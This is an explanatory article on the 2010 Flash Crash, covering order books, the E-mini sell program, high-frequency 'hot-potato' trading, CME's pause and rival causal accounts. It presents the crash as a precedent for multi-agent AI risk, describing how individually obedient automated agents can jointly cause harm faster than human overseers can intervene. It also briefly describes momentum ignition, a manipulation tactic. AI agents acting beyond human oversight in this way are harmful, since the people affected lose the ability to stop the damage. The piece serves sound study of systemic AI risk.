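# The 2010 Flash Crash and automated trading as a precedent for outcomes produced by many AI agents

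## How do automated markets work, and why is a stock market crash cited in debates about AI?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices followed by a quick recovery. The best-known case, called the Flash Crash, hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indices fell by 9% and more than a trillion dollars of value disappeared within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* Prices then regained most of the loss almost as quickly. Computer programs acting for many separate owners did much of the buying and selling.

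AI researchers now cite the crash as a precedent for the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that take several steps to pursue a task with little supervision. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call it one of the best-known historical examples of autonomous agents destabilising the system they act in. How good a precedent it is depends heavily on the mechanics of trading.

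### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of the waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell at each price. Most of these are limit orders, instructions to trade at a stated price or better. A limit order may never execute if the market doesn't reach its price. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best price available. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, warns investors in *Understanding Order Types* that the last traded price is not necessarily the price a market order will get, and that a large order may execute in pieces at several prices.

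For example, suppose a share last traded at $20.00 and an investor sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The exchange matches the order with the highest bid first, then the next highest, until it has found buyers for all 1,000. Here are two possible order books, one well filled and one thin.

| Bid price | Shares wanted (full book) | Shares wanted (thin book) |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 300 | 100 |
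| $19.99 | 300 | 100 |
| $19.98 | 400 | 100 |
| $19.90 | 500 | 100 |
| $19.75 | 500 | 200 |
| $19.00 | 500 | 400 |
| $18.50 | 500 | 100 |
| $17.00 | 500 | 100 |

In the full book, the order uses up the top three rows. The last shares sell for $19.98, so the price has fallen by two cents, and the seller collects $19,989. In the thin book, the same order runs through six rows. The last shares sell for $19.00, a fall of 5%, and the seller collects $19,537. The company is the same in both cases, but the thin book has less liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

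A second investor in this example owns 200 of the same shares and has left a stop-loss order at $19.50, which is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to that level. When triggered, it becomes an ordinary market order. In the full book, the price never gets near $19.50, so the order is not triggered. In the thin book, the first investor's sale triggers it, and the 200 shares go to the only bidders left, half at $18.50 and half at $17.00. The second investor wanted to sell at about $19.50 but receives an average of $17.75. The price is now 15% below where it started, low enough to trigger any other stop-loss orders between $19.00 and $17.00.

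This is a feedback loop, in which agents react to a signal that their own actions change. The owner of a stop-loss order can guard against part of the problem by also setting a minimum price. In the SEC's example, the order triggers at $3.00 but won't sell below $2.50. The order may then find no buyer, leaving the owner with a falling share.

### Who supplies the bids

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so markets depend on traders called market makers, who stand ready both to buy and to sell and who hold little stock for long. A market maker might bid $19.99 for a share and offer to sell at $20.01, hoping to earn the two-cent difference many thousands of times a day. Market makers risk being left with many shares while the price drops.

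That danger limits how much selling market makers will absorb. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, starts from a model by Huang and Wang in which being in the market continuously costs money, so market makers choose to carry too little risk to offset a large burst of selling. They buy during such a burst only after the price has dropped far enough to pay them for the extra risk. A crash can therefore happen in this model without any bad news. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trading account in the market where the 2010 fall began, the busiest share-index market in the United States, and the figures fit the model. Over four days, including the day of the crash, the combined net holdings of all the accounts they classed as short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, worth a little over $300 million, which is small for such a busy market.

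Specialists on the old trading floors had privileges of time and place, along with obligations about how they traded. By 2010 they had largely been replaced by private firms that traded by computer for their own profit and had neither the privileges nor the obligations. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), published less than four months before the crash, describes this change. These firms might cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second of placing them, and most had no direct customers who could press them to keep quoting in difficult conditions. The SEC asked the public whether this was "phantom liquidity" that would disappear when investors most needed it, or whether the many fleeting orders added up to a fairly stable market. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading had improved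 many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types of it may make periods of stress worse.

Many of these firms are high-frequency traders (HFTs). The term has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes. Here it means a firm whose programs trade very often, in fractions of a second, and hold small positions. These firms try to be faster than their competitors, because a microsecond's lead can decide who gets a trade, so they rent space for their servers next to the exchange's machines. Some HFTs act as market makers. Others look for small price differences between markets or bet on where a price will go in the next moments.

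Because so many programs react to the order book, one trader can also try to trigger trades by the others. The SEC's 2010 release describes a strategy called momentum ignition, in which a trader rapidly submits and cancels orders, and makes a few real trades, to make other firms' algorithms start buying or selling more aggressively. The trader may also try to trigger other people's stop-loss orders.

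Large investors such as pension funds and mutual funds may want to sell far more than the book can absorb at once, and the table above shows what a single large order would cost them. They therefore use execution algorithms, which are programs that split a large order into small ones and send them by a fixed rule. One common kind of rule ties the pace of selling to market activity. If the rule is to sell 10% of the previous minute's volume, and 20,000 shares changed hands, the program sells 2,000 in the next minute. If volume then jumps to 100,000, it sells 10,000. This makes sense when high volume means many willing buyers, but less sense when intermediaries are passing the same shares back and forth. An algorithm of this type, with no limit on price, was running on 6 May 2010.

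### How a fall in one market reaches another

The 2010 crash began in the market for the E-mini, the electronically traded future on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. A future is a contract whose final value depends on the price of something else on a fixed date. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) introduced the E-mini in 1997 at one-fifth the size of its original S&P 500 future. One contract is worth $50 times the index, and according to CME Group's *Trading the S&P 500*, it settles exactly to the index value at expiry. Someone who buys one contract at 1,100 points and holds it until it expires at 1,150 gains 50 points, or $2,500, without owning any shares. In May 2010 a contract was worth somewhat more than $50,000.

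All trading in the E-mini happens on one electronic platform, which fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. Everyone can see the quantities waiting at the ten price steps above and below the last trade, but not who placed the orders. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the E-mini attracts more money than any other US share-index product, and they cite work by Hasbrouck showing that, of these products, it also contributes the most to price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. Share traders therefore watch sharp moves in the E-mini closely.

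An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is another way for investors to hold many shares at once. It is a pooled fund whose own shares trade on an exchange throughout the day at market prices. ICI's *ETF Basics and Structure* describes how large financial institutions can give the fund a specified basket of securities or cash in exchange for new ETF shares. If the ETF's price drifts away from the value of its holdings, these institutions can profit by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The State of Connecticut's *Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* explains that this trading is expected to bring the two back together.

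Such trading is called arbitrage, and it also ties the price of the future to the prices of the shares. Suppose the shares in the index stand at 1,100 points and heavy selling has pushed the E-mini down to 1,095. An arbitrageur buys the E-mini and simultaneously sells the shares, or an ETF that tracks them. Leaving aside interest and dividends, the five-point gap is worth $250 per contract once the two prices meet. The purchase supports the price of the future, while the sale pushes down the shares. Because arbitrageurs usually have to act quickly, they tend to sell to bids already waiting in the book, using them up. This normally keeps prices consistent across markets, but in a rout it spreads selling from Chicago to New York within moments, even though the arbitrageurs have no opinion on whether shares are overpriced.

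### The argument from precedent

Writers on AI usually cite the Flash Crash in a sentence or two without spelling out their reasoning. The full argument requires six premises. Below, a "principal" is the person or organisation whose instructions a program or agent follows.

1. Many principals each direct an automated agent.
2. Each agent does roughly what its principal told it to do.
3. The agents react to one another.
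4. Their joint result is one that nobody chose.
5. That result unfolds faster than people can intervene.
6. General AI agents, working on all kinds of tasks, will share these features.

Many general AI agents, each obeying its own principal, may together cause harm that no principal chose, too quickly for people to stop it.

Premises 1 to 5 are claims about a market on a particular day, so trading records can in principle confirm or refute them, but premise 6 is a forecast that those records cannot settle.

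Premise 2 matters because it distinguishes the crash from an ordinary software fault. If a program had malfunctioned, the remedy would be to test that program better, and we would learn little from the crash about agents that work properly. The word "roughly" allows for a program that exactly followed an instruction its owner had written badly.

The agents in premise 3 can react to each other without communicating. In the example above, neither investor knew of the other, and one's sale triggered the other's only by changing the price. Hammond and colleagues add that a market can become unstable when agents with similar strategies respond to the same signal and all try to sell at once.

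Premise 4 describes an emergent outcome, meaning a result of many agents interacting that none of them was instructed to bring about. The premise can hold even if some participants could have foreseen trouble or profited from it, because it is about what they aimed to do. It would be false if somebody had set out to cause the crash and succeeded.

Hammond and colleagues attribute the speed in premise 5 to competition. They argue that it forces firms to use trading agents much faster than the people who oversee them, which leaves those people less able to react when something goes wrong. Without that speed, the outcome would still be unwelcome, but somebody could notice it and stop it.

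### Why obedience to each user may not be enough

The argument is relevant to a common proposal for making AI safe: an AI system should simply do what its user tells it to do. Under this proposal, people keep control of the decisions, and developers don't have to settle which values a machine ought to hold. It also addresses the danger of an AI system pursuing aims that its user never gave it.

If premises 1 to 5 describe the Flash Crash correctly, the harm happened even though that danger was absent. Hammond and colleagues make the general point under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". By alignment they mean getting a single AI system to act according to its principal's values and preferences. They argue that capable agents that meet this standard can still jointly produce disastrous outcomes, even when their objectives are very similar. Conflicts of interest between the principals make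 the problem worse but aren't required for it to occur.

The stop-loss order in the thin book is a small example. It executed exactly as instructed, and its owner got $17.75 for shares that had traded at $20.00 moments earlier. A program that followed instructions more closely would have done the same. The first seller's program had no instructions about the second investor, and neither owner could see how thin the book would be when both orders arrived.

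More cautious instructions from each principal would not obviously help either. A market maker may tell its program to stop quoting when prices move strangely, which is prudent for that firm. But if every market maker does this, the bids disappear together, and the next sale meets conditions like those in the right-hand column of the table. A program that disobeyed its instructions would not clearly serve anyone better. Stop-loss orders exist because some price falls are real and lasting, and an investor whose program refused to sell during one could fairly complain.

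Hammond and colleagues want more safety research on getting AI systems to cooperate on behalf of their principals. They concede that agents can do less when their principals' interests conflict sharply, but think pure opposition is fairly rare. They also consider the infrastructure through which agents interact, including tools to monitor and shape those interactions. In a stock market, that infrastructure is the exchange, which can monitor every order in its book and stop matching them.

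## What happened on 6 May 2010?

The SEC investigated the crash together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. Their staffs issued a preliminary report twelve days after the crash and a final one on 30 September 2010. The final report is still the main account of the afternoon. Its description of E-mini trading draws partly on early work by Kirilenko and colleagues, who quote the report at length in their own paper. All times here are Eastern. CME's documents use Chicago time, which is an hour earlier.

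| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | HFTs trade more than 27,000 contracts and add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056 points and CME's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, trade at one cent |
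| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

### A thin market by early afternoon

News from Europe had worried investors since the morning. The cost of insuring against a default by the Greek government rose, and investors moved money into safer assets. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes early trading as a "significant, but not extraordinary" down day. According to the final report, the broad share indices stood 9–10% below their opening level at their lowest. They fell 5–6% in the four and a half minutes after 2:41 p.m., so a good part of the day's loss came before anything unusual happened.

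Traders had also been withdrawing their bids. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini book fell from about $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. For SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, it fell from about $275 million to $200 million.

### The sell program

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The investigators didn't name the seller, but *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company wanted to hedge a large portfolio of shares. If the index fell further, its gain on the futures would offset part of its loss on the shares. In a reply to the final report, CME Group put the portfolio at $75 billion and said the orders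 were legitimate and in line with market practice.

The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The whole order was worth about one and a half times all the bids then in the order book. It produced the largest change in any trader's daily position in the E-mini since the start of the year. Other traders didn't know the order's total size because the algorithm sent it to the market in small pieces.

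The preliminary report notes that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. But Pete Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the company sold faster than others had with orders of that size, and that it sold into an order book already depleted by the day's earlier price falls.

At first there were enough buyers. HFTs, other market makers and long-term investors bought E-minis, and so did arbitrageurs, who sold SPY or the individual shares in the index at the same time. But the market makers would hold only small amounts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who were probably arbitrageurs bought most of the excess, so much of the selling pressure in Chicago reached New York as sales of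 shares.

The price then fell much faster. The E-mini and SPY each lost about 3% from the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44. HFTs had slowed the fall in its first minutes by buying, but now they aggressively sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had collected, competing with the sell program for the remaining bids. The slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

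### Hot-potato trading and the 9% rule

By 2:45 too few long-term buyers and arbitrageurs were left to take the contracts, and HFTs began buying them and reselling them to each other. The investigators called this a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

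Each of these firms was trading in its ordinary way. HFTs buy contracts hoping to resell them within moments. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues show that HFTs often resell at the price they paid, which traders call scratching. But when the only available buyers are other HFTs, each new owner also wants to resell the contract quickly.

All this made the market look busy. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, E-mini volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, while buy orders in the order book were disappearing. The sell program's pace depended only on volume, so a contract that passed through five HFTs counted five times, even though no one had yet bought it to hold.

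The HFTs traded 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds. Under the 9 per cent rule, this added roughly 2,430 contracts to what the program would try to sell over the following minute, even though the HFTs' net purchases were only about 200 contracts.

This is a feedback loop, and simple algebra shows when it becomes dangerous. Suppose trading unrelated to the program is B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times before reaching someone who keeps it. If V contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 0.09V in the next, and total volume in that next minute is B + 0.09kV. Here are the program's sales in an invented example where B and the starting volume are both 20,000.

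| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,610 | 2,975 | 3,139 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,744 | 5,844 | 8,111 |

When each contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, the program's own sales barely affect its pace. If each contract changes hands five times, the pace rises and then levels off at just under 3,300 contracts a minute. Above about eleven changes of hands (1 divided by 0.09), the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts or the traders stop passing them on. The company's instructions are the same in all three rows, and the only difference is what other firms' programs do with the contracts.

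The program sped up that afternoon. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or some 2,600 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in the five or six minutes afterwards, or around 7,000 a minute. Kyle concludes that the hot-potato volume made the sale faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. But some of the later volume must have come from real buyers returning, so trading among HFTs cannot explain the whole acceleration.

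In the program's defence, CME Group points out that the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising, and that it accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell most steeply. The 9% rule allows for such a low share because the program worked from the previous minute's volume, so it lagged whenever trading accelerated. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new.

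The same lag limits how much of the crash the loop can explain. The most frantic HFT trading came in the last seconds before the low, so most of the extra selling it required of the program fell in the recovery. The loop could have worsened the crash itself only through the rise in volume during the earlier minutes. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall to blame on the program.

### The five-second pause

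By 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth that morning. Those contracts were worth about $55 million at the time.

Donohue (2010), CME Group's chief executive, described the final price drop to regulators in detail in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*. Several traders sold 1,100 contracts within about half a second, and the price fell 12.75 points, or 1.2%. The last 6 of those points took five thousandths of a second, as stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts executed. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, which had been a quarter of a point for most of that hour, widened for an instant to 6.5 points.

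CME's system then stopped matching orders. It has a safeguard called Stop Logic, which CME designed for cascades of stop-loss orders like the small one in the thin book described earlier. The safeguard works in this order:

1. When a trade takes place, the system works out which stop-loss orders the new price would trigger.
2. If executing those orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction, the system pauses trading.
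3. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The pause lasted five seconds for the E-mini and up to 20 for some other contracts.
4. The system then holds an auction, as it does at the start of every trading day, to set a single opening price. Normal trading follows.

The safeguard had paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. A separate rule for halting share trading nationwide did not take effect on 6 May, because at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the Dow was down by just under 10%.

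The E-mini lost 5.1% between 2:32 and the pause. It reopened at 1,056.75, three-quarters of a point above its low, and reached 1,097 within three minutes. In the 23 minutes after the pause, it gained 6.4%.

CME Group attributes the recovery to the pause, which gave traders time to supply the missing bids. The final report is more cautious, but it records that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that a pause might help because it removes an advantage fast firms have in continuous trading, where they gain by taking the last few bids before anyone else can. The auction then brings everyone's orders together at one time. They recommend that exchanges use short pauses more.

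The claim that the pause caused the recovery is an inference from one event. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause, and CME was praising its own product. The price had also fallen far enough by then to attract bargain hunters, who might have come anyway. The big seller didn't start the recovery by stopping, because its program kept selling, at a faster rate, while the price rose. New buyers must therefore have arrived in large numbers.

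Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for their arrival. Around the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades began to reach the public data feed with growing delays, so traders who relied on it saw increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the reports as late, as the rules required. This happened shortly after CME's pause, and prices began to recover immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices, then returned once they could tell which ones were old. Or perhaps the delay was only a symptom of very heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary and accept that the feed may have needed the pause to recover. On this evidence, the fall ended at the pause, which may well have helped to end it, but nobody has shown that prices would have kept falling without it.

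### The second crisis, in single shares and funds

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, nearly two minutes after the E-mini reached its own. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, fell to one cent, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Donohue gives the time of the one-cent price as 2:47:54, while Aldrich and colleagues quote another account that gives it as 2:49.

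The bids for these shares had disappeared because many trading firms had their own safeguards, which automatically paused trading when prices moved too sharply. Staff then had to check whether their firm's data and systems were sound. According to the final report, some firms came back with smaller quantities and others withdrew from the market altogether. Each decision was prudent for the firm that made it, but together these decisions left few bids for other sellers.

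Extra sell orders reached the exchanges at the same time. Brokers usually send small investors' orders to firms called internalizers, which fill them from their own holdings, but that afternoon the internalizers passed most or all of these orders on to the exchanges. Many were stop-loss orders that the falling prices had triggered.

The New York Stock Exchange also had a safeguard, which slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly. It took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for Accenture at 2:46:10. Unlike the E-mini, which trades only on CME, these shares also traded on many other exchanges and platforms, so a pause at one exchange could not pause the whole market. Donohue, who was defending the approach of his own exchange, CME, believes that sell orders went to those other venues, where there were fewer bids, and drove the price down further. Some people told the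 CFTC and SEC staffs that the slowdown drained liquidity from the market, while others said it gathered buy orders that then absorbed some of the selling.

Stub quotes made the cheapest trades possible. Some market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A market maker who didn't want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, a placeholder such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000 that nobody expected to execute. These quotes were harmless as long as the order book contained better ones.

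In the thin book described earlier, the two sales used up every bid down to $17.00. If a market maker had also left a stub quote of one cent, the next market order to sell 100 shares would have executed at that price, and the seller would have received one dollar. Accenture's one-cent trade happened this way. The same could happen to buyers. Aldrich and colleagues quote an account in which Apple traded briefly at almost $100,000 a share. The exchanges' systems were working normally when they matched these orders.

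Exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more from their price at 2:40, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs, who suggested several possible reasons. A market maker in a fund normally protects itself by trading the shares that the fund holds, which is hard when their prices are swinging sharply. Small investors had also left many stop-loss orders on these funds. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for nearly all of these funds. The rules allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond, but stopping the orders may have cut sellers off from bids that were still available on Arca.

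About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 price, and many of these trades came from small investors' orders. Firms began quoting again as they finished their checks, and by about 3:00 most shares were trading close to their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

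## What caused the crash?

Every account of what caused the crash is inferred from records. Aldrich and colleagues say the cause is hard to establish because researchers have never seen the code of the programs that were trading, and because so much happened within a few minutes that a coincidence is easy to mistake for a cause. The proposed causes include a clumsy sale, high-frequency traders, late price data and a man in London who placed orders he meant to cancel. Premise 4 of the argument from precedent, that nobody chose the result, depends partly on which of these mattered.

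### One large sale in a thin market

In the CFTC and SEC staffs' account, the crash began when the mutual fund company sold 75,000 E-mini contracts in a market already short of bids. The sale took about 20 minutes on 6 May, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) blames the feedback loop between market volume and the program's selling pace, although the loop had most of its effect after the market reached its low.

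Some people in the business did not believe the staffs, Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported. CME Group pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. Nautilus calls the order large but "basically unremarkable", since Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. The firm said it was one of many investors trading E-minis that day and had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

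Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, quantify this doubt. Economists have usually assumed that selling 1% of a firm's shares lowers the price by at most about 1%. The company sold futures equal to about 0.03% of the value of all US shares, which was about $15 trillion. On the usual assumption, the sale would have lowered the market by at most about 0.03%, too little to have caused the crash.

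Kyle and Obizhaeva think this reasoning fails in very busy markets. They measure time by counting market events instead of seconds, and by that clock the US share market as a whole runs about 225 times faster than the market for a less traded individual share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of the daily volume of such a share every day for 225 days. They estimated the size of the effect from about 400,000 orders in US shares between 2001 and 2005. For the Flash Crash their formula works like this:

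1. The starting point is a share that trades $40 million a day and typically moves 2% a day. Selling 1% of a day's volume lowers its price by 0.05%.
2. The company sold 1.49% of an average day's volume in index futures and shares combined, so multiply by 1.49.
3. The combined market was about 6,600 times busier than the benchmark share, and the effect grows with the cube root of that ratio. Multiply by 18.75.
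4. The combined market was calmer than the benchmark, moving about 1.07% a day. The effect varies with the ratio of the two volatilities raised to the power 4/3, so multiply by 0.434.

The predicted fall is about 0.6%. This is 20 times the usual estimate, but the E-mini fell by 5.1%. Other assumptions about volatility and how closely the markets are connected raise the prediction to 2.9% at most. Of the five crashes that Kyle and Obizhaeva studied, the Flash Crash is the worst fit.

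| Crash | Actual fall | Fall predicted from the size of the sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 25% | 46.4% |
| October 1987 | 32% | 16.8% |
| George Soros's sales, three days after the 1987 crash | 22% | 6.3% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 6 May 2010 | 5.1% | 0.6% |

The size of the sale alone does not explain how far prices fell. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the speed of the sale explains the rest. Two earlier sales of similar size had taken five and six hours, roughly fifteen times as long as this one. In a model they developed with Wang, other traders take very fast selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, and the temporary part of the price fall grows in proportion to the speed. Fifteen times 0.61% is about 9%, more than the market lost. The model also predicts that prices rebound when no news arrives, even while the selling continues. This rebound would answer CME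 Group's objection that the program sold more than half of its contracts into a rising market.

The multiplication is rough, however. Only about 35,000 contracts had been sold by the time the price reached its low, which cuts the prediction from size alone to under 0.3% and the figure adjusted for speed to about 4%. The formula has no term for speed because it is based on orders that were mostly executed carefully over several days. It also uses the previous month's volume and volatility, so it doesn't account for how few bids were left in the E-mini book that afternoon. The speed of the selling and the shortage of bids could each explain part of the gap, and one event isn't enough to separate their effects.

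### Fast traders who behaved as usual

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail investment advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the volatility on the day of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the survey in the 2014 version of their paper, then use account records to test whether high-frequency traders did anything unusual.

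More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini on 6 May. The researchers selected accounts that had traded actively on at least one of the three previous days and had kept their net holdings near zero during and at the end of those days. About 200 accounts qualified. The researchers classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders (HFTs) and the rest as market makers. The average HFT traded about 30 times as often as the average market maker. Because the classification relied on trading from the earlier days, an HFT that panicked on 6 May would still count as an HFT, and the panic would be visible in the data.

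High-frequency traders (HFTs) seem to have traded much as usual on 6 May. Their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, compared with the sale of 75,000. According to the researchers, nobody could pick out 6 May from a chart of these holdings with the dates removed. The HFTs' share of all trading fell from 34% to 29%. The researchers also tested whether HFTs' holdings responded differently to second-by-second price movements between 2:32 p.m. and the pause. Only one of the effects they estimated for that period had changed significantly, whereas the slower market makers' pattern did change.

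On ordinary days, high-frequency traders (HFTs) appear to notice when the best bid is nearly used up and sell to it before slower traders can. Kirilenko and colleagues found that HFTs normally accounted for 34% of the selling that hit waiting bids. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts traded at each best bid before it disappeared, then fell to 15% just after the price dropped.

For example, suppose buyers are bidding for only 100 more contracts at the best price of 1,080 points, and a pension fund's program is about to sell 50. An HFT sells 100 contracts to those buyers first. The program then has to sell its 50 at the next bid, a quarter of a point lower, and gets $12.50 less for each contract. When buying and selling are balanced, HFTs do this in both directions and the effects mostly cancel out. During a one-way fall, it always pushes the price down and removes bids as they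 are becoming scarce.

The 2014 version states that HFTs "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They traded in the same way on 3, 4 and 5 May without a crash, so the way they traded can't explain why the crash came on 6 May. The sale and the shortage of bids can explain the timing, because both were new that day. But the same way of trading can do more damage under new conditions. With the same sale but slower intermediaries, the market might have fallen less far or less quickly.

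This evidence doesn't completely clear the HFTs. The decline lasted only about 800 seconds, a small sample for detecting changes in so many effects. A test that averages over those 13 minutes may also miss a short burst, such as the sale of about 2,000 contracts just before the pause. And the 16 accounts don't cover all fast trading. Kirilenko and colleagues put some very active arbitrageurs in a different category because they held larger positions, though an appendix calls them "High Frequency Arbitragers". Outsiders probably can't check any of this, because the records are confidential. The CFTC later cut off academic access to them, which stopped the researchers from measuring how much the HFTs' habits cost the slower market makers. The published version of the paper makes the narrower claim that the HFTs' trading pattern did not change.

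### The broken link between Chicago and New York

The arbitrageurs who bought E-minis and sold SPY in effect connected the large seller in Chicago to buyers in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that this link failed. A seller who then keeps selling in Chicago can find buyers only there, and the price has to fall much further to attract them.

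They used trading records from Waddell & Reed itself, an unusual source. They estimate that the link between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27 p.m., a minute before the pause, and was restored at about 2:53:33. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they add that prices of the same shares had also drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. They call their evidence "suggestive".

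The steep fall began at 2:41, more than three minutes before the link broke, so the failure could have deepened only the last minute of the fall, which was the worst.

The breakdown in arbitrage may also have been an effect of the selling. Aldrich and colleagues measured how quickly SPY's order book on the Nasdaq exchange responded when the E-mini's price changed. Until the pause, it responded within the usual seven or eight milliseconds, so SPY was still following the E-mini when arbitrage stopped working. After the pause, they found no response until about 2:55. For about three minutes during the recovery, traders paid the equivalent of five or more index points more for SPY than for the E-mini, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close within moments.

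Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs left the profit untaken because they had reached their position limits. Firms that guarantee traders' positions cap how much each trader may hold in one instrument, even if an opposite position elsewhere cancels the risk. Arbitrageurs normally alternate between buying and selling E-minis, so their holdings stay small. That afternoon, the trade involved only buying E-minis for several minutes, and the arbitrageurs may have filled their limits and had to wait for newcomers with spare capacity. This is a conjecture, since the limits aren't public. If it is right, the heavy selling disrupted the arbitrage that kept prices linked, which made the remaining selling more damaging.

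### Late prices and scattered venues

Nanex, a company that sells market data, drew attention to problems with the data itself. About four months after the crash, Joe Flood reported in *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash* that the New York Stock Exchange had admitted for the first time that it had sent out its prices late. According to a later account by an advisory committee to the CFTC and SEC, reported by ForexLive (2010), the exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were late by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes from 2:44 p.m.

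A late quote can do harm when prices are falling. If an exchange's bid for a share has dropped from $40.00 to $39.50 but the public feed still shows $40.00, that exchange seems to offer the best price, so sell orders go there and execute at $39.50 or lower. Traders who also subscribe to the exchange's own faster feed see two different prices for the same share at the same time, and a cautious firm will stop trading until it knows which is right.

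These delays began at 2:44, though, three minutes after the E-mini had started its steep fall in Chicago, a separate market with its own data. The delays may plausibly explain why firms stopped quoting individual shares, but they are a poor explanation for the E-mini's fall. The late SPY trade reports described earlier began closer to the start of the crash, but may have been only a symptom of it.

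Some observers proposed that HFTs had deliberately overloaded the exchanges with orders, but regulators concluded in September 2010 that this was not a major factor. Aldrich and colleagues compare the crash with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any day before. Traders were nervous then too, and the E-mini followed a similar path over the same hour of the afternoon, but without the sudden plunge. Heavy message traffic in a falling market was evidently not enough to cause a flash crash, at least with the systems of 2011.

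Nanex also argued that the big seller's program only placed offers and waited, and never sold to bids already in the book. If so, other traders would have initiated every one of its trades, and the program could hardly have used up the bids, which would undermine the official account. But Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's own records, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which makes Nanex's version hard to sustain.

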